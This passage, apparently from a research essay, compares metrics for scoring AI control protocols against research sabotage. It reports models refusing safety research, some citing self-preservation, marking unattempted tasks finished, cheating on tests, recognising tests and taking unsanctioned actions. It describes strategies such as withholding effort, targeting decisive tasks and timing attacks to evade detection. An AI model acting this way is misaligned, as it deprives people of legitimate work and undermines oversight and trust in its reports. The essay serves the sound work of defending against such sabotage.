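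That is a sensible precaution, but the safety score is also an average and has the same weakness. Rabanser and colleagues weight low-, medium- and high-severity violations at 0.25, 0.5 and 1. An agent with low-severity violations in 4% of tasks and one with high-severity violations in 1% both score 0.99. The paper also reports the frequency and severity of violations separately, which distinguishes the two agents. The weights convert ranks to numbers in a way that Srivastava advises against, since nothing in the data shows that a high-severity violation is only four times as bad as a low-severity one.

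The score differs from expected total damage in two other ways. It counts only the worst violation in each task, so three minor breaches in one task score the same as one minor breach. It also measures how agents normally behave, not what they could do if they tried, and the study excludes adversarial attacks. Newer models broke fewer rules, and severe violations were rare.

### Expected shortfall

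Expected shortfall, also called conditional value-at-risk, is the average loss in the worst few percent of cases, such as the worst 5%. Ordinary value-at-risk is the loss at the threshold of the worst 5%, so it doesn't measure how large losses get beyond that threshold.

With the two protocols that each have an expected damage of 100 researcher-days, the results are:

| Protocol | Expected damage | Value-at-risk, 95% | Expected shortfall, worst 5% |
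|---|---|---|---|
| A: each act has a 1% chance | 100 | about 140 | about 150 |
| B: 1% chance that all succeed | 100 | 0 | 2,000 |

B's expected shortfall is 2,000 researcher-days, because the worst 5 years in 100 consist of one year with 10,000 researcher-days of damage and four with none. Value-at-risk makes B look perfectly safe, because the bad year is rarer than the 5% cut-off. Only expected shortfall shows that B has the larger risk of disaster.

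Nagaraj and Lee get a similar result when they set a $2,500 limit on an agent's financial losses. As they add safeguards, the 99% value-at-risk falls below the limit, but the expected shortfall never does, because a few irreversible transfers, typically about $80,000 each, still get through.

Researchers use expected shortfall to score AI systems. *Risk-Sensitive Agent Compositions* (2025) minimises it when combining several AI agents. *SHARP* (2026), which measures social harms from language models, uses the average over the worst 5% of prompts as its main safety statistic. For cumulative damage, though, expected shortfall must be calculated over whole deployments or years, because the worst 5% of individual tasks would not show whether harms from thousands of tasks tend to occur together.

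Unlike the mean, the expected shortfall of a total can be less than the sum of the separate shortfalls. It is never more, and it equals the sum when the losses always rise and fall together. If a company's two research departments have expected shortfalls of 150 and 200 researcher-days, the company's is at most 350. When both departments use copies of the same model, it would be prudent to plan for a figure close to 350.

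The larger problem is estimating the distribution of total damage. A red team can estimate the average success rate from a few hundred attempts, but those attempts all face the same protocol, so they provide little evidence about how often a protocol contains a flaw that lets every attack through. If the company can simulate 100 deployments, expected shortfall over the worst 5% averages only five results. Expected shortfall therefore works better as a supplement to expected total damage than as a replacement.

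Srivastava recommends tail measures only when the distribution of losses is defensible, and otherwise a stress scenario, a severe but plausible case with no probability attached. For instance, the company might assume that its reviewers miss every act of sabotage for a month. With 2,000 attempts a year, each doing five researcher-days of damage, that month's damage would be about 830 researcher-days, more than eight times the expected damage for the whole year.

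## Counting successful subtle attacks

Expected total damage needs a price for every error, and people may disagree about whether a false result cost five researcher-days or fifty. They will more often agree on whether an attack succeeded. A company can therefore leave out the prices and count successes. Let I₁ be 1 if the first attempted attack succeeds and 0 if it fails, and so on for all A attempts. The count is

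N = I₁ + I₂ + … + I_A

If every successful attack does one unit of harm, the average of N equals the expected total damage. For a threat that requires many bad acts, the company will also want to know the probability that N reaches Z, the smallest number of bad acts that together cause an unacceptable outcome.

### One attack

Suppose an agent changes one line in a program that scores experiments, and 40 later papers use the program. Another agent invents 100 measurements for a single paper, working on it over two tasks. The number of attacks depends on the unit:

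| Unit | Changed program | Invented data |
|---|---|---|
| Altered lines or data points | 1 | 100 |
| Tasks in which the agent acted | 1 | 2 |
| Papers with a wrong result | 40 | 1 |

The invented data can be counted as 100 attacks or as one, depending on the unit. The unit also determines which agent looks worse, because the second made 100 times as many alterations but the first spoiled 40 times as many papers.

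UK AISI's *Incident Report* shows the same problem in real data. In July 2026, agents in a cybersecurity test took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. This was not research sabotage, but AISI still had to choose a unit for counting it. It found 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs, which gives 16 actions per 100 runs or a rate of 8% of runs. AISI adds that the 19 cases were not separate incidents, because most came from one sustained line of activity by one agent. The count of 10 runs is more useful for estimating how often a run goes wrong, though the 19 actions will matter more to someone who has to clean up afterwards.

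The success rate, the number of acts and Z all have to use the same unit. Suppose sabotage succeeds in 0.1% of 10,000 tasks, which is 10 successes. If each task has 100 steps and a company mistakenly applies the 0.1% to steps, it will count 1,000 successes, 100 times too many. With a Z of 20 tasks, 10 successes looks fairly safe, but 1,000 looks hopeless.

Another drawback of small units is that bad steps often cluster, because the steps of one task usually serve one plan. If an average of 1,000 bad steps a year occur independently, the count typically varies by about 32 from year to year. If they come in an average of 10 blocks of 100, because the agent spoils whole tasks, the count typically varies by about 316.

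For research sabotage, the task seems to be the best unit for counting attacks. Reviewers accept or reject a task's result as a whole, the company knows how many tasks it assigns, and a red team can record which ones it sabotaged. By this definition, the agent that changed the scoring program made one attack, and the 40 spoiled papers count toward its severity.

### One success

The company also has to decide when an attack counts as successful. Suppose its agents sabotage 2,000 tasks in a year and reviewers accept 200 of the spoiled results. Colleagues correct 60 of these before anyone uses them. Of the other 140, 50 lead somebody to a different conclusion. The company could count 200, 140 or 50 successes.

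An attack succeeds if its harmful result takes effect before anyone blocks or corrects it. Research takes effect when other people start to rely on it, so the count here is 140. A test can measure acceptance sooner, but the count of 200 accepted attacks includes errors that did almost no harm. Counting only attacks that changed a conclusion would take longer, and someone would have to judge what people would have concluded without the attack.

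The difference between attempts and successes can be large. All 19 actions in AISI's test were attempts, but the most serious ones failed. AISI found that some had a limited effect outside the test but that, as far as it could tell, none had caused real harm.

### The argument from Z

The argument by Buhl and colleagues that an AI research agent can be safe despite some mistakes depends on a count. In their hypothetical set-up, the agent works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper. The developer then resets the data centre. The argument has three steps:

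1. Effective research sabotage takes at least Z bad acts.
2. The agent's acts are wrong in at most a fraction ε of cases.
3. A run of n acts therefore contains at most nε errors on average, and if nε is far enough below Z, the agent is unlikely to commit Z bad acts in that run.

The limit ε is supposed to come from debate, a training method in which AI systems argue over whether an answer is right and a judge decides who wins. Training continues during deployment to keep the error rate from drifting above ε. Z comes from threat modelling, which means working out in advance what a saboteur would have to do.

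This argument does not depend on knowing what the agent intends. Buhl and colleagues define honesty as giving correct answers, and their worst-case assumption applies to every remaining error, deliberate or not. The company with 10,000 research tasks a year has unintentional mistakes in about 500 of them, so its ε is at least 5%. If each mistake counted as a bad act, the company would pass a Z of 20 within about two weeks, even with no sabotage.

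The company can use the same arithmetic with a narrower error rate, the share of tasks in which sabotage succeeds. If the successes are independent, N follows a binomial distribution, and the chance of reaching Z in T tasks is

P(N ≥ Z) = Σ C(T, k) ε^k (1 − ε)^(T − k), summed over k from Z to T

C(T, k) is the number of ways to choose which k tasks the agents spoil, and the rest of each term is the chance that exactly those tasks go wrong. For 10,000 tasks and a Z of 20, the results are:

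| Error rate | Mean count | Chance of 20 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 5 | under 0.0001% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 0.3% |
| 0.15% | 15 | 12% |
| 0.2% | 20 | 53% |
| 0.3% | 30 | 98% |

Doubling the error rate from 0.1% to 0.2% doubles the mean count but makes an unacceptable outcome about 150 times as likely. The argument is therefore convincing only if the company can tell these two rates apart, which is hard for events this rare.

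### How the argument can fail

Buhl and colleagues name several "defeaters", claims that would undermine the argument if true. One is that Z might fall as continued training makes the system more capable. With the error rate still at 0.1%, the chance of an unacceptable outcome rises from 0.3% to 8% if Z falls from 20 to 15, and to 54% if Z falls to 10. The agents would make no more errors than before, so the company would see no change in the count.

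Another defeater is that an agent might mislead people without writing anything false. Suppose it runs 30 experiments and writes up only the three that worked. Every sentence in the paper could be correct, so a count of false statements would be zero. The company could also count misleading papers, but graders disagree more about what is misleading than about what is false.

Errors could also add up across runs. Suppose the company divides its 10,000 tasks into 100 runs of 100. At an error rate of 0.1%, each run has an average of 0.1 successes, and 20 in one run is practically impossible. Over the whole year, however, the average is 10 and the chance of reaching 20 is 0.3%. Over two years, the average is 20 and the chance rises to 53%. Buhl and colleagues rely on the resets to keep the runs separate, but they acknowledge that a system might interfere with the resets, or that copies of one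 model might coordinate without communicating, because they are the same system. They add that the developer has to follow the planned procedure, perhaps with regular checks by outsiders.

The resets seem to solve only part of this problem, because they clear the data centre but the company keeps the papers. If spoiling the company's safety research takes 20 errors that depend on one another, the resets help by preventing the agents from coordinating. If any 20 errors would do, the agents don't need to coordinate, and Z has to apply to all the work the company still relies on, regardless of how many runs produced it.

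### Errors that occur together

The 0.3% figure depends on independence. Suppose instead there is a 90% chance that the error rate is 0.05% and a 10% chance that the protocol has a weakness that raises it to 0.55%. The mean count is still 10:

0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 55 = 10

The agents almost never reach 20 successes at the lower rate and almost always do at the higher rate. This makes the chance of 20 or more about 10%, roughly 30 times the chance with independent errors.

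Correlation can also lower the chance of reaching 20 successful attacks. If the higher rate is 1.55%, the mean count is 20, but the chance of reaching 20 is still about 10%, compared with 53% when errors are independent. The chance is lower because the protocol usually works well. In the bad case, though, about 155 attacks succeed, and a company that only checks whether the count reached 20 could not distinguish this from 20 successful attacks.

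The mean number of successes limits the probability of a year with many successes, even if nothing is known about correlation. By Markov's inequality, the probability of at least 20 successes in a year is at most the mean divided by 20, because such years add at least 20 times their probability to the mean. With a mean of 10, the limit is 50%. The true probability would equal this limit if the agents had exactly 20 successes in half of all possible years and none in the others. Agents that knew Z and could choose when to attack might get fairly close to this pattern.

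To guarantee that the chance of 20 successes stays below 1% without assuming anything about correlation, the company would need a mean of 0.2 successes, or an error rate of 0.002%. If errors were independent, an error rate of 0.11% would be enough.

There are good reasons to expect errors in AI research to be correlated, even without sabotage. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to the agents sharing weights, training data and training methods, their human reviewers sharing biases, and the research projects sharing assumptions and techniques. Suppose ten papers all support the claim that a new model is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. The chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion if their errors are independent, but could be close to 10% if they all rest on the same doubtful assumption.

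Checking for this is difficult. Bowkis and colleagues point out that a group of papers can be dependent even if no two of them are correlated, so comparing papers in pairs can miss the problem. The correlations can also change suddenly, for example if a new model gains an ability that many earlier papers assumed it would lack. It seems safer for the company to report its results under several assumptions about correlation than to present 0.3% as the chance of an unacceptable outcome.

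### Successes before detection

The number of successes also depends on how soon the company stops using the agents. Suppose reviewers catch each attack with probability c, every attack they miss succeeds, and the company stops at the first catch. Let S be the expected number of successes. With probability c, reviewers catch the first attack and there are no successes. Otherwise there is one success, and the situation is the same as at the start. Therefore

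S = (1 − c)(1 + S), which gives S = (1 − c) / c

When c is 10%, the agents succeed 9 times on average before the company stops them. If some attacks fail unnoticed, the formula becomes s/c, where s is the chance that an attack succeeds.

Because a caught attack can pass for an honest mistake, the company may become suspicious only after five catches. The agents then succeed an average of 9 times before each catch, or 45 times in total. The average would also be 45 if reviewers recognised one in five caught attacks as deliberate and the company stopped at the first one they recognised.

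| Chance of a catch, c | Mean successes before first catch | Mean successes before fifth catch | Chance of 20 before first catch | Chance of 20 before fifth catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 495 | 82% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 9 | 45 | 12% | 91% |
| 50% | 1 | 5 | 0.0001% | 0.08% |

At a c of 10%, waiting for the fifth catch turns a campaign that usually fails into one that usually works. Discovering attacks late has a similar effect. The agents make 2,000 attempts a year, or about 38 a week, so if reviewers take a week to catch an attack, about 35 more will succeed in the meantime.

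Even five catches would be too low a threshold. If reviewers also find 10% of the 500 honest mistakes, or about one a week, the company would reach five in about five weeks even if all its agents were honest. The company needs a threshold well above what honest work produces, which gives saboteurs more time.

The value of c may also be lower than it appears. Bowkis and colleagues argue that training AI systems on human approval removes the errors that people notice and leaves the ones they tend to miss. They also expect AI agents to make some mistakes that no human researcher would make, and reviewers may not think to look for these. A catch rate measured on human researchers' mistakes could therefore overstate the catch rate for AI agents.

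### Errors of unequal severity

The count of successful attacks doesn't measure how much damage each one does. Suppose one protocol lets through 30 errors a year that each waste one researcher-day, and another lets through 5 errors a year in shared code that each waste 100. The second protocol scores better on the count, although it allows 500 researcher-days of damage a year and the first allows only 30. The count also doesn't reflect that some tasks matter more to the research than others.

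This is a serious weakness when a company uses the count to rank protocols. It matters less for the argument from Z, because Z is defined by assuming that the agents choose the most harmful acts available. If Z is 20 and the agents have 12 successes, the outcome is acceptable however severe those 12 are. But this assumption makes Z low. A single bug that could ruin the whole project would bring Z down to 1, and the count would then be no more useful than the probability of catastrophe.

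The company could keep separate counts, with a Z of 20 for minor errors and 4 for major ones. It would then need a rule for mixtures, since 10 minor errors and 2 major ones are each halfway to their limit. The natural rule is to add the fractions, so that 10/20 + 2/4 = 1 and the mixture is just unacceptable. But this gives a major error the weight of five minor ones, and with enough categories, the weighted count becomes a total of damage. Counting is therefore most useful when the successes are fairly alike, or when nobody can defend a set of weights.

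### Intent and the honest baseline

A harder objection to answer is that a single error does not show whether anyone intended it. Investigators have a similar problem when they suspect a nurse or doctor of murder. In most murder cases, somebody clearly killed the victim, but Green, Gill and colleagues (2022) explain in *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?* that in these medical cases there is also doubt about whether any killing took place.

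In a control evaluation, deliberate errors can be told apart from honest ones because the red team can record which errors it made on purpose. Real work has no such record, so the usual response is to count the errors above the honest baseline instead of classifying each one. With 800 flawed results and a baseline of 500, the excess is 300, and nobody has to decide which results make it up.

*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the security company CrowdStrike, reports a test of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 on 50 programming tasks, with and without irrelevant details about who the code was for. The model wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases without such details and in 27.2% of cases when the instructions mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet. It gave 250 answers to each version of the instructions, so the excess was about 20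 vulnerable programs, but no one could tell from any single program whether the mention of Tibet had caused its flaw.

With 120 altered versions of the instructions, chance alone could have produced a few gaps of that size. But CrowdStrike found several significant gaps, including for mentions of Falun Gong and the Uyghurs, so chance is a less likely explanation for the whole pattern. The cause is still unknown. CrowdStrike thinks the developer probably did not train the model to write insecure code for these groups, and suggests that the model may have picked up negative associations by accident. An excess can be evidence that something is making the work worse without being evidence of sabotage.

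Small campaigns are also very hard to detect by counting the excess. Even if the company finds every flaw and knows that honest agents make 500 mistakes a year on average, the yearly count of honest mistakes will range from about 457 to 543 in 19 years out of 20. A campaign of 2,000 successes would be unmistakable, but one of 20 would be too small to distinguish from this variation, even though 20 is enough to reach Z.

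Medical monitoring has the same limitation. *Evaluation of an automated safety surveillance system* describes a check for excess deaths after 23,020 heart bypass operations in Massachusetts. The system raised an alert when a patient's odds of dying within 30 days were at least twice the expected odds. For a company with flaws in 5% of 10,000 results, doubling the odds would raise the number of flawed results from 500 to about 950.

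The baseline may be wrong. If the company knows only that honest agents would have made between 400 and 600 mistakes, then 800 flawed results mean an excess of between 200 and 400. *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests* (Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues, 2003) applied a running test for excess deaths to the elderly patients of Harold Shipman, an English doctor who murdered many of the people in his care. The test could have raised an alarm in 1985 or in 1997, depending on the data source and the comparison group.

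A suitable baseline for AI agents is hard to find. Human researchers are unsuitable if Bowkis and colleagues are right that AI research could contain more errors than equivalent human work, even after human review. Last year's agents are also unsuitable if this year's are more capable. Suppose last year's agents made 500 honest mistakes, and this year's make 400 honest mistakes and 100 deliberate ones. A company comparing the totals would find no excess.

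The company also has to decide what honest work includes. Bowkis and colleagues cite a test in which Claude Opus 4.7, given impossible programming tasks, tried to cheat 45% of the time. An agent that cheats to get a good score may not be trying to damage the research. If the company counts cheating in the baseline, the baseline will be high and will change with the difficulty of the work; otherwise, the excess will include a lot of behaviour that is bad for the research but is not sabotage.

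The company can expect to find an excess in its real work if a campaign needs 2,000 successes, but if the campaign needs only 20, the company has to rely mainly on attacks that a red team makes and records.

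## Loss of research quality

If an agent keeps its best ideas to itself or works with half the effort it could, its results contain nothing false and a count of successful attacks stays at zero. Loss of research quality includes this harm, because it measures the value of the research and not the number of attacks. It is the share of research value lost relative to the honest baseline:

L = (V_honest − V_actual) / V_honest

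V_honest is the value of the honest baseline, and V_actual is the value of what the company got. L is the regret, V_honest − V_actual, divided by V_honest. If honest agents would have produced research worth 1,000 units in a year and sabotaging agents produced 750, the regret is 250 units and L is 25%.

For weight theft, researchers can score safety and usefulness separately, because an agent can do excellent work while it waits for a chance to steal the weights. In research sabotage, the harm is that the work is worse than it should be, so a single measure of the work's quality captures much of both safety and usefulness.

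Research losses should be measured against the same baseline for every protocol. Suppose honest agents would produce 1,000 units of research value without safeguards. Under a light protocol, honest agents produce 900 units and sabotaging agents 800. Under a very restrictive one, honest agents produce 300 and sabotaging agents 290. Compared with honest work under the same protocol, the losses from sabotage are 11% and 3%. The restrictive protocol looks better on this measure only because its restrictions have already removed most of the value that sabotage could destroy. Compared with the common baseline of 1,000 units, the total losses are 20% under the light protocol and 71% under the restrictive one.

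### Stand-ins for the honest baseline

Nobody can observe the honest baseline for a real project. If the agents sabotaged the work, no honest version exists. Giving the project to another copy of the model does not help, because the copy probably has the same aims.

A red team can estimate the loss more accurately by having a model do each test task twice, once normally and once while trying to sabotage the work, and asking graders to compare the results. But this estimate will be too low if the model already holds back in its normal work. For example, if the model could produce 1,000 units, normally produces 800, and produces 600 when told to sabotage, the red team would measure a 25% loss when the true loss is 40%.

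One stand-in for the baseline is an earlier model that the company trusts, perhaps because it is too weak to scheme competently. Its work is probably honest, but if the new model is more capable, the comparison understates the loss, just as it understates an excess of errors. The old model's work is still a useful minimum, because if the new agents' research is worth less, the company has no reason to use the new agents, whatever the cause.

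Human researchers are another possible baseline. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), a study of ten known alignment failures, uses a human baseline of 28 people, all with at least a year of technical AI safety experience and a paper on the relevant failure. The paper warns that even these people may not represent the strongest alignment researchers, since those at frontier companies may have more time, resources and incentive to develop good ideas. A human baseline can also be too low or too high, because an honest model might do better or worse than the people.

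The company could also test the same model on tasks with known answers. This keeps the model's ability fixed and makes grading easy, but such tasks are not typical of research. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues argue in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that benchmarks can overstate or understate what AI systems do in real use, because they favour tasks that are easy to specify precisely and grade automatically, and cheap and quick to run. Bowkis and colleagues distinguish crisp tasks, such as proving a mathematical result, from fuzzy ones, such as deciding what a paper implies, where reasonable experts may disagree. Known answers exist mostly for crisp tasks, so an agent that did those honestly and spoiled only the fuzzy ones would get a perfect score.

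In an invented example, the true loss is 25%, and 400 of the 1,000 units come from tasks that the company can check, which the agents leave alone:

| Baseline | Value of baseline | Value of the agents' work | Apparent loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work by the same model | 1,000 | 750 | 25% |
| Earlier trusted model | 700 | 750 | −7% (a gain) |
| Human researchers | 900 | 750 | 17% |
| Tasks with known answers | 400 | 400 | 0% |

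All the stand-ins understate the loss in this example, although the loss would appear to be 38% if human researchers could produce 1,200 units. The known-answer tasks seem best for tracking one model over time, and comparison with the earlier model seems best for deciding whether to use the new one at all. Neither gives a trustworthy value of L for open-ended research.

### Wrong results, delay and false reassurance

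Sabotage can lower the value of research by making results wrong, slowing progress, or reassuring people with false results that lead them to make bad decisions.

If somebody finds the error behind a wrong result, the company can repeat the study. But an agent can also slow research without introducing any errors. It might suggest nine reasonable experiments and leave out the one that would have settled the question, so that a two-month project takes five months. The company still gets a correct answer and may never learn that it could have come sooner.

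Bowkis and colleagues distinguish researchers who know they have failed to find a way to align the next model from researchers who have failed but are confident that they succeeded. A company that knows the research failed can wait, but one that is falsely reassured may release a misaligned model.

Suppose a company has a new model with a 10% chance of being dangerously misaligned. If it is, releasing it would cost $20 billion. The company could instead spend six more months and $300 million making the model safe, which we assume for simplicity always works. It commissions a study to find out whether the extra work is necessary.

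Without any study, the company would do the extra work, because it costs $300 million and releasing the model untested has an expected cost of $2 billion. With a correct study, the company would do the extra work only if the model is dangerous, for an expected cost of $30 million. The honest study is therefore worth $270 million.

| What the study delivers | What the company does | Expected cost | Loss of the study's value |
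|---|---|---|---|
| Correct finding | Delays only if the model is dangerous | $30 million | 0% |
| No finding | Delays for six months | $300 million | 100% |
| "Safe", whatever the truth | Releases the model | $2 billion | 730% |

Sabotage that prevents the study from reaching a conclusion costs the company $270 million, while sabotage that always produces the finding "safe" costs $1.97 billion, about seven times as much. The loss can exceed 100% of the study's value because a study that leads to a worse decision than no study has negative value. A false finding that a safe model is dangerous would cost at most $300 million.

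The result depends on the numbers. If the chance of misalignment were below 1.5%, or if six months of delay cost more than $2 billion because a less careful competitor would get ahead, the company would release the model even without a study, so the false finding would be no worse than having no study. But for a company that would otherwise be cautious, false reassurance can easily do more harm than months of delay.

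The example also covers only one release, whereas Bowkis and colleagues describe a plan in which each generation of agents helps produce the evidence that the next is safe. If a false finding got a misaligned model approved, that model would work on the safety assessment of its successor. In most sciences, later work tends to correct false findings, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research cannot rely on this because the company may release a misaligned model before anyone finds the error.

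A company that reports L as one percentage could hide its most important part, the loss from false reassurance. Two protocols might each lose 10% of research value, one through slower work and the other through a small chance that false reassurance leads to a disastrous release. Estimating the loss from false reassurance separately would be better, even if the estimate is rough.

### When a few tasks carry most of the value

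Some research tasks are probably worth far more than others. Most of a company's 10,000 yearly tasks might be minor checks and routine experiments, while a few determine which safety method it adopts. If ten tasks carry half the value, each of them is worth 5% of the total, and each of the other 9,990 is worth about 0.005%.

If agents sabotage ten tasks and completely destroy the value of each, the loss depends almost entirely on which ones they choose:

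| How the agents choose ten tasks | Decisive tasks hit, on average | Average loss of value |
|---|---|---|
| At random from all 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.1% |
| At random from 100 that include the decisive ten | 1 | 5% |
| The decisive ten | 10 | 50% |

The same number of successful attacks can reduce research quality 500 times as much when the agents know which tasks matter. Even if they can only narrow the choice to 100 candidates, the average loss rises from 0.1% to 5%.

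Even the 0.1% average loss for ten randomly chosen tasks is misleading, because it falls between two very different outcomes. In about 99% of cases, the tasks include none of the decisive ones, and the loss is about 0.05%. In most of the remaining cases, they include one, and the loss is about 5%.

An average over tasks does not reveal the problem. If the agents do excellent work on 9,990 tasks and ruin the decisive ten, 99.9% of the year's tasks are done well, but half the value is lost. Random testing has the same weakness, since a sample of 500 tasks will more often than not include none of the decisive ten.

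Weighting each task by its value would fix the average, but the company would have to know the weights. Sometimes it does, for instance when a study will determine whether it releases a model. In other cases, a routine experiment matters only because of a surprising result, so nobody could have weighted it correctly beforehand. This uncertainty also limits sabotage, since the agents may be no better at guessing which tasks will matter. For a control score, though, it seems wise to assume that they can recognise the obviously decisive tasks and to grade those separately.

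### Sabotage and refusal in UK AISI's case study

An agent that could destroy half the value of a research programme might not be inclined to do so. The research-assistant tests in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* measure this inclination in four models: Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, and GPT-5. Another AI model plays the user and invents the results of the assistant's actions, so those actions can't do any real damage.

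The researchers built each scenario by varying four factors:

- the purpose of the research, which was either general or safety-relevant, such as making a model less inclined to preserve itself
- the activity, such as writing training data or summarising experiments
- whether the research would change the assistant itself or a different model
- whether the assistant worked alone or with a user

There was no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models. An AI grader flagged a small share of the conversations, but people read a selection of these and found that all were false alarms. The models had usually given reasonable grounds for choices that were not the best.

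Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Opus 4.5 often refused to help, especially with safety-relevant research, while Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 refused much less. Refusals depended mainly on the purpose of the research. Whether the research would change the assistant itself had no overall effect. The models justified some refusals by saying that self-preservation is valid in certain circumstances, or that a model should not help to train itself. All four models date from 2025, so these results may not apply to newer ones.

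A refused task produces no value, so it raises L as much as a task that an agent quietly ruins and nobody relies on, even though an open refusal lets the company give the work to someone else. In the scenarios without a user, Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often marked a task as finished without attempting it, so a company that measured its agents' output by counting finished tasks would have missed these refusals.

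The reported rates also depend on how the researchers count repeated attempts. The model playing the user could return to an earlier point in a conversation and try again, often after a refusal. When an assistant refuses the first time and complies the second, the scenario's refusal rate is 100% if any refusal counts, 0% if only the last attempt counts, and 50% if the attempts are averaged. The case study keeps these counts separate.

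All these rates measure models' tendency to sabotage, not the damage it causes. The graders judged whether a model had sabotaged its task, but didn't estimate how much the research would have been worth without the sabotage. A spoiled training set that wasted a few hours would add as much to the rate as one that ruined a new model.

The result is limited evidence even about the models' tendencies. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment*, a summary covering the three Anthropic models, warns that sophisticated models might sabotage research only when they are confident of success. Some of the models also mentioned that they might be in a test. Sonnet 4.5 did so in 26.5% of cases, or 36.3% when it could reason before answering, compared with 12.7% and 17.1% for the early Opus 4.5.

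*Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (Kumarage, Bauer and colleagues, 2026) faces a similar difficulty. It tested 11 models on more than 1,000 scenarios covering seven kinds of risk, including research sabotage. The rate of risky behaviour for all seven risks combined ranged from 14% to 73% between models. Newer generations had much lower rates, but Kumarage and colleagues suggest that they may have become better at recognising tests. A falling rate is therefore weak evidence that the damage in real use would fall too.

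### How badly honest agents can fail

Honest agents do not reliably produce good research, so a bad paper is weak evidence of dishonesty. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) shows how unreliable they are. The study used the central research question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to answer each question, with six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power for experiments. An author of each original paper graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would.

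This method addresses some of the problems with the stand-ins described above. The questions are open-ended, the agent cannot look up the answers, and the graders have spent months on the same problem. But the method is expensive. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they might have preferred their own approach.

Both papers were clear rejections. One, on controlling the personality traits of language models, scored 2 out of 6. The other, on detecting when a model for tabular data has become unreliable, scored 1. The agents handled the engineering well, running hundreds of experiments and fixing most technical problems by themselves, but they failed at judgement. The graders objected to poorly chosen data and experiments, and to conclusions that did not follow from the evidence.

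Many of the agents' failures resemble what a saboteur who was withholding effort might do:

- One agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five.
- Both agents left more than half of their budget for model use unspent.
- Both dropped ambitious ideas after small, weak tests.
- When AI reviewers rejected their drafts, they added caveats instead of rethinking the research.
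- They ignored explicit instructions about how long to explore and how long the paper could be.

Kirgis and colleagues do not attribute any of this to sabotage. They read the logs and code and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results to make a paper more convincing. The agents began with more marketable claims and dropped them when the evidence went against them. Helper agents invented or misrepresented results in five cases, but the main agent caught all five before the final draft. The review could not rule out that agents withheld ideas, because ideas they never wrote down would not appear in the logs or code. Still, poor judgement explains the results well enough.

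A second test, with GPT-5.6 Sol working on the tabular-data question, produced similar failures. This agent spent its whole $3,000 in just over two days and left most of its time unused, whereas the agent in the first test left most of its money unused. The evidence comes from only two research questions, and other kinds of research might suit the agents better.

The quality score may have little room to fall. The two papers averaged 1.5 on a scale whose lowest score is 1. If that were typical of honest work, agents that deliberately wrote a worthless paper every time would lower the average by only half a point. Reviewers who saw one of those papers would have no particular reason to suspect sabotage. The metric should work better for engineering tasks, where honest agents usually succeed and a fall would stand out.

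Honest failure can also cause false reassurance. The agent working on tabular data tried a few ways of detecting unreliability from the model's internals, and when they failed, it concluded that no such method could work. The grader, Viet Nguyen, called this "a huge leap". An agent that checked a model for a few signs of scheming and then declared it safe would make the same kind of mistake. The honest baseline must therefore include some false reassurance, and L measures only what sabotage adds to that baseline.

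### Is quality worth measuring?

The best argument for this metric is that it covers everything that makes research less useful, including choosing a dull question or ending a promising project early. People would struggle to agree on how many attacks such choices count as, but if they make the research worth 20% less, L is 20%.

But calculating that 20% requires someone to judge the value of the research, and experts disagree about this. In 2014 and again in 2021, NeurIPS organisers had two committees review the same papers. Kirgis and colleagues report that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of accept-or-reject decisions, and that about half of the variation in scores was subjective.

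Using more reviewers would help with random disagreement. If half the variation in one reviewer's scores is subjective, and reviewers differ independently, averaging four reviewers' scores cuts the subjective share to a fifth. But it doesn't correct mistakes that all the reviewers share. Bowkis and colleagues argue that human judgement is systematically flawed for some research tasks, so a larger panel could be more confident in the wrong answer.

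AI reviewers are cheaper, but it is unclear how much they add. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, the agents' own AI reviewer never accepted a draft, which matches the human graders' verdicts. But both final papers were bad, so this does not show whether the reviewer could recognise a good one. It was also more lenient, mostly giving a "weak reject" to papers that the human graders rejected outright.

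The value of research can also take a long time to become clear. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, which was widely accepted in the 19th century as the substance that carried light. Physicists abandoned the idea only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. A panel of leading physicists in 1880 would probably have given good research on the aether a high score. An AI company might have only weeks to decide whether to trust a safety study.

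Finally, quality can fall for innocent reasons. The company might have moved on to harder problems, or agents might be openly refusing some of the work. A change of settings can also lower quality. Before their main experiment, Kirgis and colleagues ran the same model on the same questions without letting it reason at length, and its papers were too poor to send to the graders.

This objection is less serious when a company is deciding whether its agents are worth using, because it then needs to know how good their research is, whatever the reason. But if the company wants to know whether the agents are sabotaging it, it can learn very little from a fall in quality alone.

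The metric is most convincing in a red-team test in which the same model does the same tasks twice, once normally and once as a saboteur, and experts grade both sets of results without knowing which is which. Hard tasks and strict graders affect both sets, so the difference between them is mostly due to the sabotage, although the company may need many tasks to measure it. Including the obviously decisive tasks would keep the average from hiding the largest losses. The comparison would still miss any idea that the model withheld both times.

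## When the measures disagree

A company that scores its protocols on all four measures may find that no protocol is best on all of them. Suppose the company with 10,000 research tasks a year is choosing between two new protocols, A and B. Ten decisive tasks again carry half the value of the year's research, or 5% each. A red team tests how often a single catastrophic act, such as stealing the model's weights, gets past each protocol. It also makes 100 subtle attacks, one on each of the ten decisive tasks and 90 on ordinary tasks. Redoing a spoiled task takes two researcher-days.

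| Measure | Protocol A | Protocol B | Better protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of catastrophe, for one attempt | 1% | 5% | A |
| Successful subtle attacks, out of 100 | 60 | 20 | B |
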